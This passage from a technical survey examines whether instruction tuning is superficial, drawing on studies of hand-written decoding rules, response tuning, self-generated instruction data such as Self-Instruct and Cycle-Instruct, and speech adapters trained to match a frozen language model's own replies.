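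### Three hand-written rules

If such different kinds of training all lead to instruction following, the change they make may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change by hand. They give each possible next token *w* a score *r*, turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and multiply those by the base model's own:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x) \propto e^{\,r(w,\,x)}$$

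*Z* makes the results sum to one. Because the two are multiplied, a token has to be reasonably likely under both. A score of *r* multiplies a token's weight by *e* to the power *r*.

One rule raises the score of the end-of-sequence token in proportion to the length of the answer, by 15 points over 250 tokens. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely relative to other tokens. Another changes the scores of 15 tokens by a fixed amount everywhere. It takes 6 points from "should" and 5 from "I", words with which base models often begin a needless refusal, and adds a point to exclamation marks and to symbols used in lists and headings. The last rule takes 1.5 points from any token that has already occurred in the answer. (In the published code it also covers the words of the instruction, which makes the model less likely to repeat the question.)

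With these rules and no training, Llama-2-7B wins 24.4% of the time, about as often as the best narrow tuning. Removing any one rule lowers the win rate, to 10.4% without the stopping rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the fixed token changes. The rules contain no information about which answer suits which instruction, so that must come from the base model.

But Hewitt and colleagues wrote the rules after watching the model fail, and they adjusted the scores using 56 practice instructions. The answers are also not very good. Of the three they print, they consider only one really good, an explanation of kickball, though they say many others were more reasonable.

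### A second study, with human raters and refusals

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, developed response tuning independently and tested it on four newer base models. They used the answers from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly, a set of 15,000 pairs written by people. Three students rated replies to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and found about 5% of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B's acceptable. Response tuning raised this to 97% with Alpaca's answers and 87% with Dolly's or LIMA's. Tuning on the full pairs raised it to 99% with Alpaca, 96% with Dolly and 93% with LIMA. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of tuned model, it preferred the response-tuned one 35% to 46% of the time, which agrees well with Hewitt and colleagues' 43%.

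The effect also appeared without training. An and colleagues deleted the questions from URIAL's prompt and kept only the example answers, and GPT-4 rated the output of two base models about as highly as with the full prompt. In another test, they had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 news passages in a friendly assistant's tone, then tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The tuned model gave short but suitable answers to instructions, though this is less surprising given the tone of the rewritten passages.

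Refusals are a harder test because the model has to refuse only when a refusal is the right response. An and colleagues mixed up to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers. The training data showed the paired models, but not the response-tuned models, which request each refusal answered. The table shows the average share of unsafe requests that the models refused after this training, for some of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

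| Base model and source of ordinary answers | Answers only, no refusals added (%) | Answers only, 500 refusals (%) | Full pairs, 500 refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 42 | 88 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIMA | 38 | 85 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 39 | 62 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 21 | 49 | 89 |
| Gemma-2-2B, LIMA | 24 | 35 | 69 |

An and colleagues conclude that response-tuned models approach the refusal rates of paired ones. That holds for some combinations of model and dataset but not for others. Even with Llama and LIMA, where the response-tuned model did better, it also refused 29% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, against 13% for the paired model. The refusals in the training data also reveal more about the request than ordinary answers do, because many state a reason, for example that the model can't explain how to commit a crime. So a base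 model can often connect a refusal with the requests it fits, but training on pairs makes that connection much more reliable.

### What a win rate of 43% leaves out

A win rate of 43% is short of parity, and the opponent was only a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples. The human comparisons in An and colleagues' study give a better idea of the shortfall. For Llama-3.1-8B, raters called 72% to 82% of comparisons ties. When they had a preference, they chose the paired model roughly three times as often as the other model. An and colleagues found that in those cases the paired model had often picked a format better suited to the request. Seeing instructions during training therefore teaches a model when to use each of the answer styles it has learned.

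The narrow-tuning results are weaker still. A model that wins 15% to 24% of the time against a modest opponent is following instructions in some sense, but few people would want to use it. These experiments are strong evidence that tuning does not create instruction following from nothing, but much weaker evidence that curated pairs are unnecessary.

A more serious problem is that chat win rates can favour the less accurate model on hard tasks. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using the judging prompt from LIMA, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. On questions that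 require combining two facts, the judge did favour the more accurate model. Still, a win rate on everyday requests largely measures the style of a model's answers, so it can't show whether tuning adds any ability to reason.

### Reasoning

Raghavendra and colleagues therefore counted errors. With 100 training examples, Llama-3-8B had already made most of its improvement in format. Its errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full 7,500 examples. Across maths, coding, instruction following and two-step questions, accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as

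$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

with *b* fitted separately for each model and task. They conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. They also allow that the model may have learned to apply reasoning it already had, which a believer in the hypothesis could accept.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is style. They froze all of a base model except its output layer, which converts internal vectors into token scores, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version's predictions. This training can make the model favour some words over others but can't change how it processes the text. Training only the output layer removed all the unsafe answers that full tuning removed, and on average it recovered 78% of full tuning's gain in truthfulness and 58% of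 its gain in maths.

One of their examples shows where the rest went. A shopper buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen. Base Llama-2 adds up the three prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new output layer it works step by step and gets every subtotal right, then adds $204, $160 and $330 to make $894. The chat model gets $694, which is correct. Better organisation had fixed most of the problem without fixing the sum. (The chat model had also gone through training on human feedback, so not all of the remaining gap is due to instruction tuning.)

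Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both critiques go astray because nobody had defined "superficial". Their definition concerns information. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they take the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

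The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough for many complex tasks once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the reported lengths are upper bounds.

The base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. School arithmetic and the English needed to follow a word problem don't fit into 545 bytes, so they must have been in the base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a few examples only need to bring a model to a high score, not to its best possible one. They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer is a poor way to look for short programs, since other methods need less information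 and score higher.

This is the most convincing version of the claim, but it is narrower than the original. The last part of the improvement takes more information. To reach its best score, the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits in maths and 25 million on IFEval, which tests explicit formatting instructions. Full post-training also raised the best GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training data included the training sets for both benchmarks, which could explain part of the effect. Still, no program they tried on the pretrained model matched the improvement.

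Reinforcement learning may supply much of what tuning on examples does not. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on GSM8K by rewarding correct answers, after different kinds of preliminary tuning. Their score counts a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. The model reached 35.0% with no preliminary tuning, 60.7% after tuning on correct worked solutions, and 69.3% after tuning on eight additions with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Eight additions with correct answers led to only 60.9%, so the order of these scores probably means little, and the gain over 35% that all three share is more important. The preliminary examples mainly taught the layout of a solution, and reinforcement learning produced the rest of the improvement.

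That fits the view that tuning on examples teaches form, but their content still matters when no reinforcement learning follows. As Misra and colleagues raised the share of corrupted solutions to 100%, accuracy after tuning alone fell from 43.6% to 13.8%.

Other recent comparisons of base and instruct models give mixed evidence. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models can keep track of things in a story. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's scores on open questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. On an implicit measure of the same ability, it brought no improvement, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. For this skill, tuning taught the model to report what it could already track. By contrast, *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) found that base and instruct models process repeated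 information differently, and cites earlier work in which tuning altered attention and internal representations. These changes affect more than wording, but they are not in themselves new abilities.

### New knowledge

Most researchers accept the hypothesis for factual knowledge. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that instruction tuning aligns instructions with what the model already knows and does not add knowledge. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as the dominant view and adds that forcing new facts into models at this stage makes them hallucinate more.

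Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff. For each event, they wrote a direct question and one that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the two-step questions. A copy tuned on LIMA answered 48%, and a copy tuned on other two-step questions, all based on older facts, answered 71%. Learning how to answer questions in general accounts for some of that gain, but the larger part came from practice at two-step reasoning.

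They also tried to put the events into the model's weights by tuning on the direct questions and answers. The base model then got 37% of the two-step questions right, and the copy that had practised two-step reasoning got 55%. So tuning can add facts that a model can use, contrary to a strict reading of the hypothesis. But it is an inefficient way to add them, since the practised copy did much better with the event in its prompt.

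## The case that a language model can write its own instruction data

If a base model already connects requests with suitable answers, it may be able to write the request-answer pairs that developers use to tune it. Supporters of this view accept that instruction data is useful but deny that people have to supply much of it.

A language model could improve by training on its own text. With a few worked examples in its prompt, as in URIAL, a base model can answer far better than it does without them. Developers can collect what the model writes under a good prompt, discard the worst, and train the model to respond that way without the prompt.

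### Self-Instruct, step by step

The best-known test is *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which used the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write instruction data and then tuned the same model on that data. Yizhong Wang also led the work on Super-NaturalInstructions.

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
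2. A prompt lists eight instructions, six from the seeds and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
3. GPT-3 sorts the new instructions into classification tasks and others, with 31 sorted examples in its prompt.
4. With worked examples of other tasks in the prompt, GPT-3 writes an input and then an output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit. In the usual order, most inputs tended to have the same label. For example, when the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences.
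5. A program discards any instruction whose wording overlaps too much with an existing one (a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more), along with requests about images or graphs. It also removes examples that give different outputs for the same input. The remaining instructions join the pool, and the process repeats.
6. The researchers tune GPT-3 on the result.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and 54% of the examples were valid in every part.

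Tuning on them still helped a great deal. The scores below are for the held-out Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, with only the task definition in the prompt.

| Model | Tuning data | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | 50,000 examples from T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT, early version | private user requests and human annotation | 40.8 |
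| GPT-3 | 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The gain of 33 points probably overstates what GPT-3 learned. In the original Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, untuned GPT-3 scored 45.0 when its prompt also contained two worked examples. In the test that produced the 33-point gain, it had no examples and nothing to show it where to stop, and Wang and colleagues found that it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but two examples in the prompt seem to help GPT-3 on this benchmark at least as much as tuning on 52,000 instructions. The gain on these tasks also levelled off after a few hundred instructions. Both results suggest that tuning made GPT-3 do by default what it could already do with a good prompt.

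A model tuned on the curated Super-NaturalInstructions data scored almost 10 points higher than one tuned on about the same amount of self-generated data, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the training and test tasks sharing a style and format. They also wrote 252 new instructions for practical uses such as emails and programming. On these, the Self-Instruct model did much better than GPT-3 tuned on either curated set, and came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT when answers with minor flaws counted as acceptable. The raters were researchers who had helped write the test, but they didn't know which model had produced each answer.

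On this second test, the tuned GPT-3 improved with more data, up to about 16,000 instructions. It did about 10% better when a later version of InstructGPT rewrote all the outputs in the training data, so GPT-3's own answers were usable but not the best available.

### Which part needs a tuned model

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, needed even fewer human examples. They took 15 from Super-NaturalInstructions, put three at a time in a prompt and had text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, write a fourth. This gave them about 68,000 examples, which they used to tune a different model, an 11-billion-parameter T5. The T5 model therefore did not write their main dataset itself, and the dataset still depends indirectly on some human instruction data, which was used to tune text-davinci-002.

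They tested how much this mattered by giving parts of the work to the untuned GPT-3. In each case, they tuned T5 on 2,000 examples and evaluated it on validation tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions.

| Who wrote the instructions and inputs | Who wrote the outputs | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| tuned GPT-3 | tuned GPT-3 | 48.7 |
| untuned GPT-3 | tuned GPT-3 | 44.2 |
| untuned GPT-3 | untuned GPT-3 | 4.1 |

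An untuned model can evidently invent tasks. Using the untuned model to write instructions and inputs lowered the score by 4.5 points. An unlucky choice of seed examples had about the same effect, since the worst of the five seed sets scored 4 to 5 points below the others.

When Honovich and colleagues read the outputs, they found that GPT-3 often began with the correct answer and then continued into repetition or tangents. A model tuned on such text learns to ramble too, so the drop to 4.1 doesn't prove that GPT-3 can't answer correctly.

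Self-Instruct also used the untuned GPT-3 to write its outputs, without any such collapse. The prompts probably explain the difference. Self-Instruct showed GPT-3 worked examples that included outputs, and cut the text off when GPT-3 began a new line with "Task:". In *Unnatural Instructions*, the prompt for outputs had no worked examples, only the task followed by the word "Output:". Honovich and colleagues thought trimming the outputs might fix the problem but didn't try it. A stopping rule was also the most valuable of the three hand-written rules that Hewitt and colleagues added to Llama-2.

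So the part that most needs a tuned model is the answer, and much of that need is for help with ending it. Tuning the generator doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In a check of 200 examples by text-davinci-002, 56.5% were fully correct, hardly more than the 54% in Self-Instruct, although different people did the checking. (Shao and colleagues' speech model avoids the stopping problem because the language model that writes its training answers is already an instruct model.)

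Honovich and colleagues also tuned the same T5 model separately on 64,000 machine-written examples and on 64,000 curated ones from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model tuned on curated data scored higher on Super-NaturalInstructions' own test (54.0 to 51.9), but the one tuned on machine-written data scored higher on T0's held-out tasks (45.7 to 44.0) and on LMentry, a test of basic language skills (42.0 to 34.6). Machine-written data can therefore match curated data of the same size, at least when an instruct model writes the answers.

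### Data for one task or one field

*SELF-GUIDE* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to make a model better at a specific task. The model gets one instruction and up to three examples, writes a few hundred more examples, and trains on them. The model used was Vicuna-7B, which was already instruction-tuned. Vicuna first writes new inputs, then answers each one with the original examples in its prompt. Simple filters remove greetings and other noise, as well as text that is much longer or shorter than the examples.

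Zhao and colleagues chose settings such as the sampling temperature using labelled data from 11 tasks, then tested on 11 others. Average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose from 33.2% to 47.7%, and the average ROUGE-L score on four generation tasks rose from 41.6 to 59.4. Their control experiments make these gains look less impressive:

- Tuning Vicuna on just the three original examples raised the averages to 45.0% and 52.9. The self-generated data therefore added only 2.7 points on classification and 6.5 on generation.
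- Tuning on the self-generated classification data with random labels still raised accuracy to 42.0%. Before tuning, 45% of Vicuna's outputs contained no valid label, and afterwards none lacked one.

On two of the classification tasks, the tuned model scored about 33%, and its mix of labels was as far from the true mix as if it had given the same answer every time on a balanced three-way task. Tuning had lowered accuracy on one of these tasks from 51.3%, and it lowered accuracy on film reviews from 90.0% to 82.2%. Some of the improvement is real, since correct labels beat random ones by 5.7 points on average, but most of the gain on classification came from learning to give a valid label.

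Training on the synthetic examples worked much better than putting the same examples in the prompt. With the examples in the prompt, classification accuracy fell to 15.2%, because Vicuna tended to continue the list instead of answering the question at the end.

Self-specialisation targets a whole field instead of a single task. In *Self-Specialization*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2023) began by observing that general instruction tuning helps little in expert subjects. On ten biomedical datasets, untuned LLaMA-65B scored 43.9. Alpaca-65B, a version tuned on data from GPT-3.5, scored 46.4, and Dromedary-65B, tuned on data that LLaMA itself wrote, scored 45.1.

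Given 80 seed examples from biomedicine, the base model MPT-30B wrote instructions, inputs and answers. A small set of added weights were then trained on 5,000 of these examples. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) rose from 30.2 to 48.4, higher than all three of the 65-billion-parameter models. In finance, with 90 seed examples and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the average F1 score rose from 33.1 to 46.0.

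Much of the biomedical gain comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, on which MPT's score rose from 8.8 to 95.2. The initial score is far below chance, which suggests that the base model usually didn't answer yes or no. Without that dataset, the average still rises substantially, from 32.6 to 43.2.

The seeds also served as training examples. They made up most of the first 100, which produced the biggest jump in performance, and improvement levelled off at around 5,000 examples. For finance, Kang and colleagues drew the seeds from the training sets of the ten datasets they tested on, so the tasks weren't strictly unseen. The generated data also included little that resembled ConvFinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables over several turns of conversation. At most 2% of the generated examples were similar to that task, and the score on it fell from 28.8 to 20.9.

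For biomedicine, Kang and colleagues also gave the model research abstracts to use while writing its answers, but this had little effect. Without worked examples in the prompt, the specialised model scored 34.6 with the abstracts and 33.7 without them. Most of the knowledge used in training was already in MPT. Kang and colleagues used no automatic filter, because removing bad examples by hand in a preliminary test made no noticeable difference.

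### Bonito and its curated tasks

Bonito is a different case because its generator learned from curated tasks. Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, tuned Mistral-7B on 1.65 million examples rebuilt from 39 existing datasets in T0's collection. Each example gives the model a passage and a type of task, such as yes-or-no questions, and trains it to write both an instruction about the passage and the answer to that instruction. The generator then turns unlabelled text from a new field into training data for another model.

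On seven datasets that include legal and biomedical text, tuning on Bonito's output raised the average F1 score of base Mistral-7B from 27.6 to 66.7. Continued next-word training on the same text raised it only to 32.0. Bonito's data also improved three already instruction-tuned models by an average of 22.1 points, while next-word training made them slightly worse.

Nayak and colleagues asked whether the models were learning about the new field or only learning the curated tasks indirectly, through Bonito's data. They tuned Mistral-7B directly on curated datasets that had the same types of task but no text from the new fields. It scored 67.5, slightly more than base Mistral had scored with Bonito's data. Further training on data from Bonito, or from a version of it specialised in these task types, added only 0.9 to 2.5 points. Most of the large gain therefore seems to come from practice at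 the type of task, which Bonito's data derives from curated data.

Nayak and colleagues also prompted ordinary instruct models to write the tasks, without training them for it. This data helped base Mistral on average but significantly lowered the score of a Mistral that they had already tuned on T0's data. They suspect that chatty answers and an uneven mix of labels caused the drop. Generated data can therefore be good enough to help a base model but too poor to improve one that is already instruction-tuned.

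### Instruction data from raw text

Base models write instructions better than they write answers, so one method, called back-translation, takes the answers from existing text and has a model write only the instructions. OSS-Instruct, a related approach in programming, gives a model a piece of open-source code and asks it for a matching instruction. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes OSS-Instruct as an attempt to depend less on powerful teacher models.

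Back-translation normally needs some seed pairs to train the model that writes the instructions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, removed them. Their method splits text into paragraphs and treats any paragraph with a question mark as a question and the rest as answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, tidies both up. One copy of it then answers the questions, and a second copy trains to recover each original question from that answer. Next, the second copy writes a question *q̂* for each answer passage *a*, and the first copy trains to recover the passage by minimising

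$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(a_j \mid \hat{q}_j)$$

In both directions, the input is the model's own text and the target is existing text, apart from the tidying. A bad synthetic question makes the target harder to predict, but the model is never trained to imitate a bad synthetic answer. That protection applies only inside the loop, because the final dataset also includes the answers that the first copy wrote.

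The next table compares Llama-3.1-8B tuned on this data with the same model tuned on complete pairs from the same source. Scores are averages over four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, except for the medical data, where they are averages over eight medical parts of MMLU.

| Source of the text | Pairs | No tuning | Cycle-Instruct | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 20,000 | 47.1 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
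| Dolly | 15,000 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Medical flashcards | 20,000 | 58.9 | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| Conversation logs | 40,000 | 47.1 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| WikiHow articles | 40,000 | 47.1 | 51.1 | 51.0 |

The self-generated pairs come close to complete pairs on every dataset except Dolly, whose instructions cover many kinds of task, while the generated instructions tended to be generic. Further rounds of the loop narrowed that gap. The wins in the last three rows are small. For the conversation logs and WikiHow, GPT-4o mini wrote the missing halves of the "complete" pairs, so those two rows compare one model's data with another's.

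"Seed-free" also applies only loosely to the first three rows, where Shen and colleagues took curated pairs and removed one half of each. Llama still had thousands of well-formed questions and answers to work from. Only the last two rows start from anything like raw text. For one of them, WikiHow, the question-mark rule found just 5,178 questions, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail on text that contains no explicit questions.

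The method filters its data without an outside judge. Each copy of the model tries to reconstruct the original text from the other's output, and the program drops the worst 5% of the data. This filtering raised the Alpaca-GPT4 score by 0.9 points and lowered the Dolly score very slightly.

Larger projects start from documents but still rely on people for the form of the instructions. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) infers what document, user and motive might lie behind real human instructions, then uses that pattern to write a million new instructions from web pages. Llama-3-8B tuned on these instructions performed comparably to models that had ten times as much data and further training on preferences. This suggests the data is good, but the comparison was not with a curated set of equal size.

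*FineInstructions* provides a controlled comparison with ordinary pretraining, but not with curated pairs. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch turned pretraining documents into more than a billion instruction–answer pairs, with at least 80% of each answer copied from the document. They then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on either the pairs or the original documents, using the same number of tokens. On MixEval, a mixture of questions from academic benchmarks, training on the pairs instead of the documents raised accuracy from 17.8% to 31.7% with 23 billion tokens and from 24.0% to 33.0% with 300 billion. The models trained on documents had no practice at answering questions, so part of this difference probably comes from familiarity with the format. An earlier method that also turned documents into questions and answers is a better comparison. It reached 27.1% with 300 billion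 tokens, so the way of making the pairs accounts for about 6 points.

People no longer write the answers, but the model is not teaching itself, because the process still depends on millions of human requests and on an instruct model that learned from earlier instruction data. The 18 million templates come from real users' queries, including some from FLAN and Dolly. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the examples that trained the smaller models in the pipeline. A separate judge model scored every pair from 1 to 5 and kept those with at least a 4.

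## The case that a frozen model's own answers can replace speech instruction data

The language model inside a speech model doesn't have to get better at anything, unlike a text model that trains on its own writing. An instruct model can already answer typed questions and summarise or translate typed text, so it only needs speech in a form it can read. Shao and colleagues call such a model a "universal decoder", meaning it can follow almost any instruction once it has the right text. If they are right, the adapter only has to make a recording as readable to the model as its transcript, and nobody needs to collect spoken requests paired with good answers.

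Recordings with transcripts are plentiful because speech recognition research has produced them for decades. One way to use them is to train the adapter until the frozen language model transcribes the recordings. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *BLSP*, with a variety of instructions that all asked for a transcription. The model got only 3.7% of words wrong on a standard recognition test, but it scored zero on translation, classifying spoken commands and judging sentiment, because it transcribed the recording instead of following the written instruction.

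They also looked at the language model's internal vector just before it begins to reply. For speech, this vector was almost the same whatever the instruction. The language model's weights hadn't changed, so the adapter must have been producing vectors that triggered transcription as well as conveying the words. Freezing the language model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will follow instructions about speech.

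### The training objective

Wang and colleagues proposed using the frozen model's own answers as the training target instead. If speech and text are well aligned, the language model should respond to an instruction in the same way whether it receives the recording or the transcript. So the frozen model *g* first answers the text version of an utterance, *y* = *g*(text), and the adapter then learns to make *g* produce the same *y* from the recording.

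For an answer of *n* tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_j \mid y_{<j},\, Z_\theta\big), \qquad Z_\theta = \mathrm{Adp}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{speech})\big)$$

where θ now stands for the adapter's weights alone and *y*₍<*j*₎ for the answer's earlier tokens. This is the same cross-entropy loss as in ordinary instruction tuning. The differences are that the model itself supplies *y*, and that only the adapter changes. If developers use an instruction, they include it in both steps.

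Cross-entropy only counts the tokens that the model happened to write. Suppose that at some point in its answer the model, reading the text, gives "hide" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" a probability of 0.4, and writes "hide". The loss keeps falling until the model gives "hide" a probability of 1 when it hears the recording, which overshoots the behaviour it should copy. *BLSP-KD* (2024) uses a variant that compares the probabilities of every token *v* in the vocabulary:

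$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j}\sum_{v} p\big(v \mid \text{text},\, y_{<j}\big)\, \log p\big(v \mid Z_\theta,\, y_{<j}\big)$$

This loss is lowest when the speech version also gives 0.6 and 0.4. It equals the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, plus a constant that the adapter can't affect. Training with this loss takes more computation because it needs the text version's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position.

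Both losses match behaviour only under the instructions that developers use in training. The hope is that the match carries over to others. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, claim that it must if training uses no instruction at all:

$$p(\cdot \mid Z_\theta) = p(\cdot \mid \text{text}) \;\Rightarrow\; p(\cdot \mid Z_\theta, i) = p(\cdot \mid \text{text}, i) \quad \text{for every instruction } i$$

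This claim is plausible only when the model's answer reflects everything in the text, which Shao and colleagues list as a condition of their method. Suppose the text includes a label for the speaker's sex, but the model gives men and women the same advice about traffic jams. With no instruction, an adapter that discards the speaker's sex would still lead the model to the same answer as the text does. It would fail when someone asks whether a man or a woman is speaking.

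### One utterance, with and without tone

Shao and colleagues show what happens to one recording from IEMOCAP, a collection of dialogues labelled for emotion. In the recording, a man says "what shall we do if they suddenly walk in on us".

They first give this transcript to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the entire input. The model responds as if to a request for advice. Its reply, which becomes the training target, is that the best course depends on the context and on who "they" are, followed by suggestions to cover up quickly, move somewhere public, discuss boundaries with the people involved and use a door chime.

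In training, the recording replaces the transcript, and there is no written instruction. An encoder turns the recording into 25 vectors per second, and the adapter merges every four into one, so a three-second recording would reach the language model as about 19 vectors in place of 11 words. The frozen model assigns a probability to each token of the saved reply, and the error signal adjusts the adapter. Before training, the vectors convey little to the language model, and advice about covering up is very unlikely. It becomes likely only when the vectors convey that someone might walk in. The reply never repeats the question in full, but it is much longer than the question, and many of its tokens depend on the question's meaning.

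The adapter can't learn anything about tone from a transcript. For a second round of training, Shao and colleagues therefore put labels around the same words, giving the speaker's gender as male and the emotion as happy. Qwen's output is now a suggested line for the speaker to say, under a heading that describes a male voice and a happy emotion. "Male" and "Happy" in that heading can't be predicted from the words of the question, so the adapter can only make those tokens likely by passing on information from the voice.

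However, only a few tokens in the reply depend on the labels, and some replies don't mention them. When Shao and colleagues labelled another speaker as a young woman, Qwen wrote about the tourist sights she had mentioned and left out her age and sex. Adding the instruction "Describe all the information you can hear" makes Qwen more likely to state the labels, but it also means that training includes an instruction again.

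### Continuing the transcript or answering it

To create training data for BLSP, Wang and colleagues prompted the language model, a Llama-2-7B tuned on the Alpaca data, to continue each text in under 40 words. They chose continuation because it is close to what a model does in pretraining and produces varied output, so the adapter is less likely to specialise in one kind of reply. They generated 8.8 million continuations from public speech recognition datasets and trained only the adapter.

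The next table compares BLSP with a cascade whose recogniser has the same encoder and adapter design and was trained on the same recordings. For the last column, ChatGPT wrote questions about 1,460 recordings and judged whether the answers were acceptable.

| System | Words wrong when transcribing (%) | Translation (BLEU) | Spoken commands (%) | Acceptable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a perfect transcript | 5.6 | 19.7 | 72.4 | 94.5 |
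| Comparable cascade | 10.8 | 13.3 | 60.4 | 88.6 |
| Adapter trained on transcripts | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BLSP, trained on continuations | 10.4 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 88.5 |
| BLSP with 10% transcripts | 6.4 | 14.9 | 77.5 | 88.3 |

BLSP's speech training included no translations or spoken commands, yet it roughly matches the cascade on both. That is good evidence that the adapter conveys meaning that the language model can use for other tasks. More surprisingly, the last row shows that mixing in a small share of transcripts improved translation and command recognition, although transcripts work very badly as the only target. They probably help because continuations don't force the adapter to get every word right. A stronger cascade using the whole of Whisper, which was trained on far more speech, still beat both versions of BLSP on translation, with a score of 16.6.

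Fathullah, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *AudioChatLlama*, gave each transcript to Llama-2-chat with no instruction, as if a user had typed it. They saved the reply and trained an audio encoder so that the recording would produce the same reply. Their recordings were short pieces cut from about 45,000 hours of English audiobooks, and many made no sense as questions. One piece ends with a signature, and the reply is a refusal to help with forgery. In another, a man named Raniero marries Francesca, and the reply repeats the fact, with a question about whether the user wants to know more about the family.

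These would be very poor examples for teaching a language model to answer questions, but they are usable for the adapter, because the reply only has to depend on the spoken words as it would on the same words in text. This is the clearest difference between self-generated targets in speech and in text-only work, where a bad answer teaches the model to give bad answers.

Fathullah and colleagues measured the match using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is 1 when a model gives every token a probability of 1. On synthesised trivia questions, Llama's own replies have a perplexity of 1.27 for Llama with the correct transcript, 1.42 for AudioChatLlama with the recording, and 1.71 for the best cascade with its own transcript. AudioChatLlama therefore avoids about two thirds of the increase in perplexity that the cascade's recognition errors cause.

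People also judged the answers to trivia questions, which Fathullah and colleagues sorted into three groups of 50 by how badly the cascade's recogniser had transcribed them. AudioChatLlama beat the cascade by 52% to 40% on the very badly transcribed questions and by 70% to 60% on the moderately bad ones, and tied at 80% on the rest. The largest lead is therefore only six questions. Sorting by the cascade's errors and not by AudioChatLlama's also favours AudioChatLlama in the groups where it leads. AudioChatLlama made mistakes of its own, such as describing the economist Joseph Schumpeter when asked about the historian Joseph Scaliger, whose name the cascade transcribed correctly.

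### Matching predictions without writing an answer

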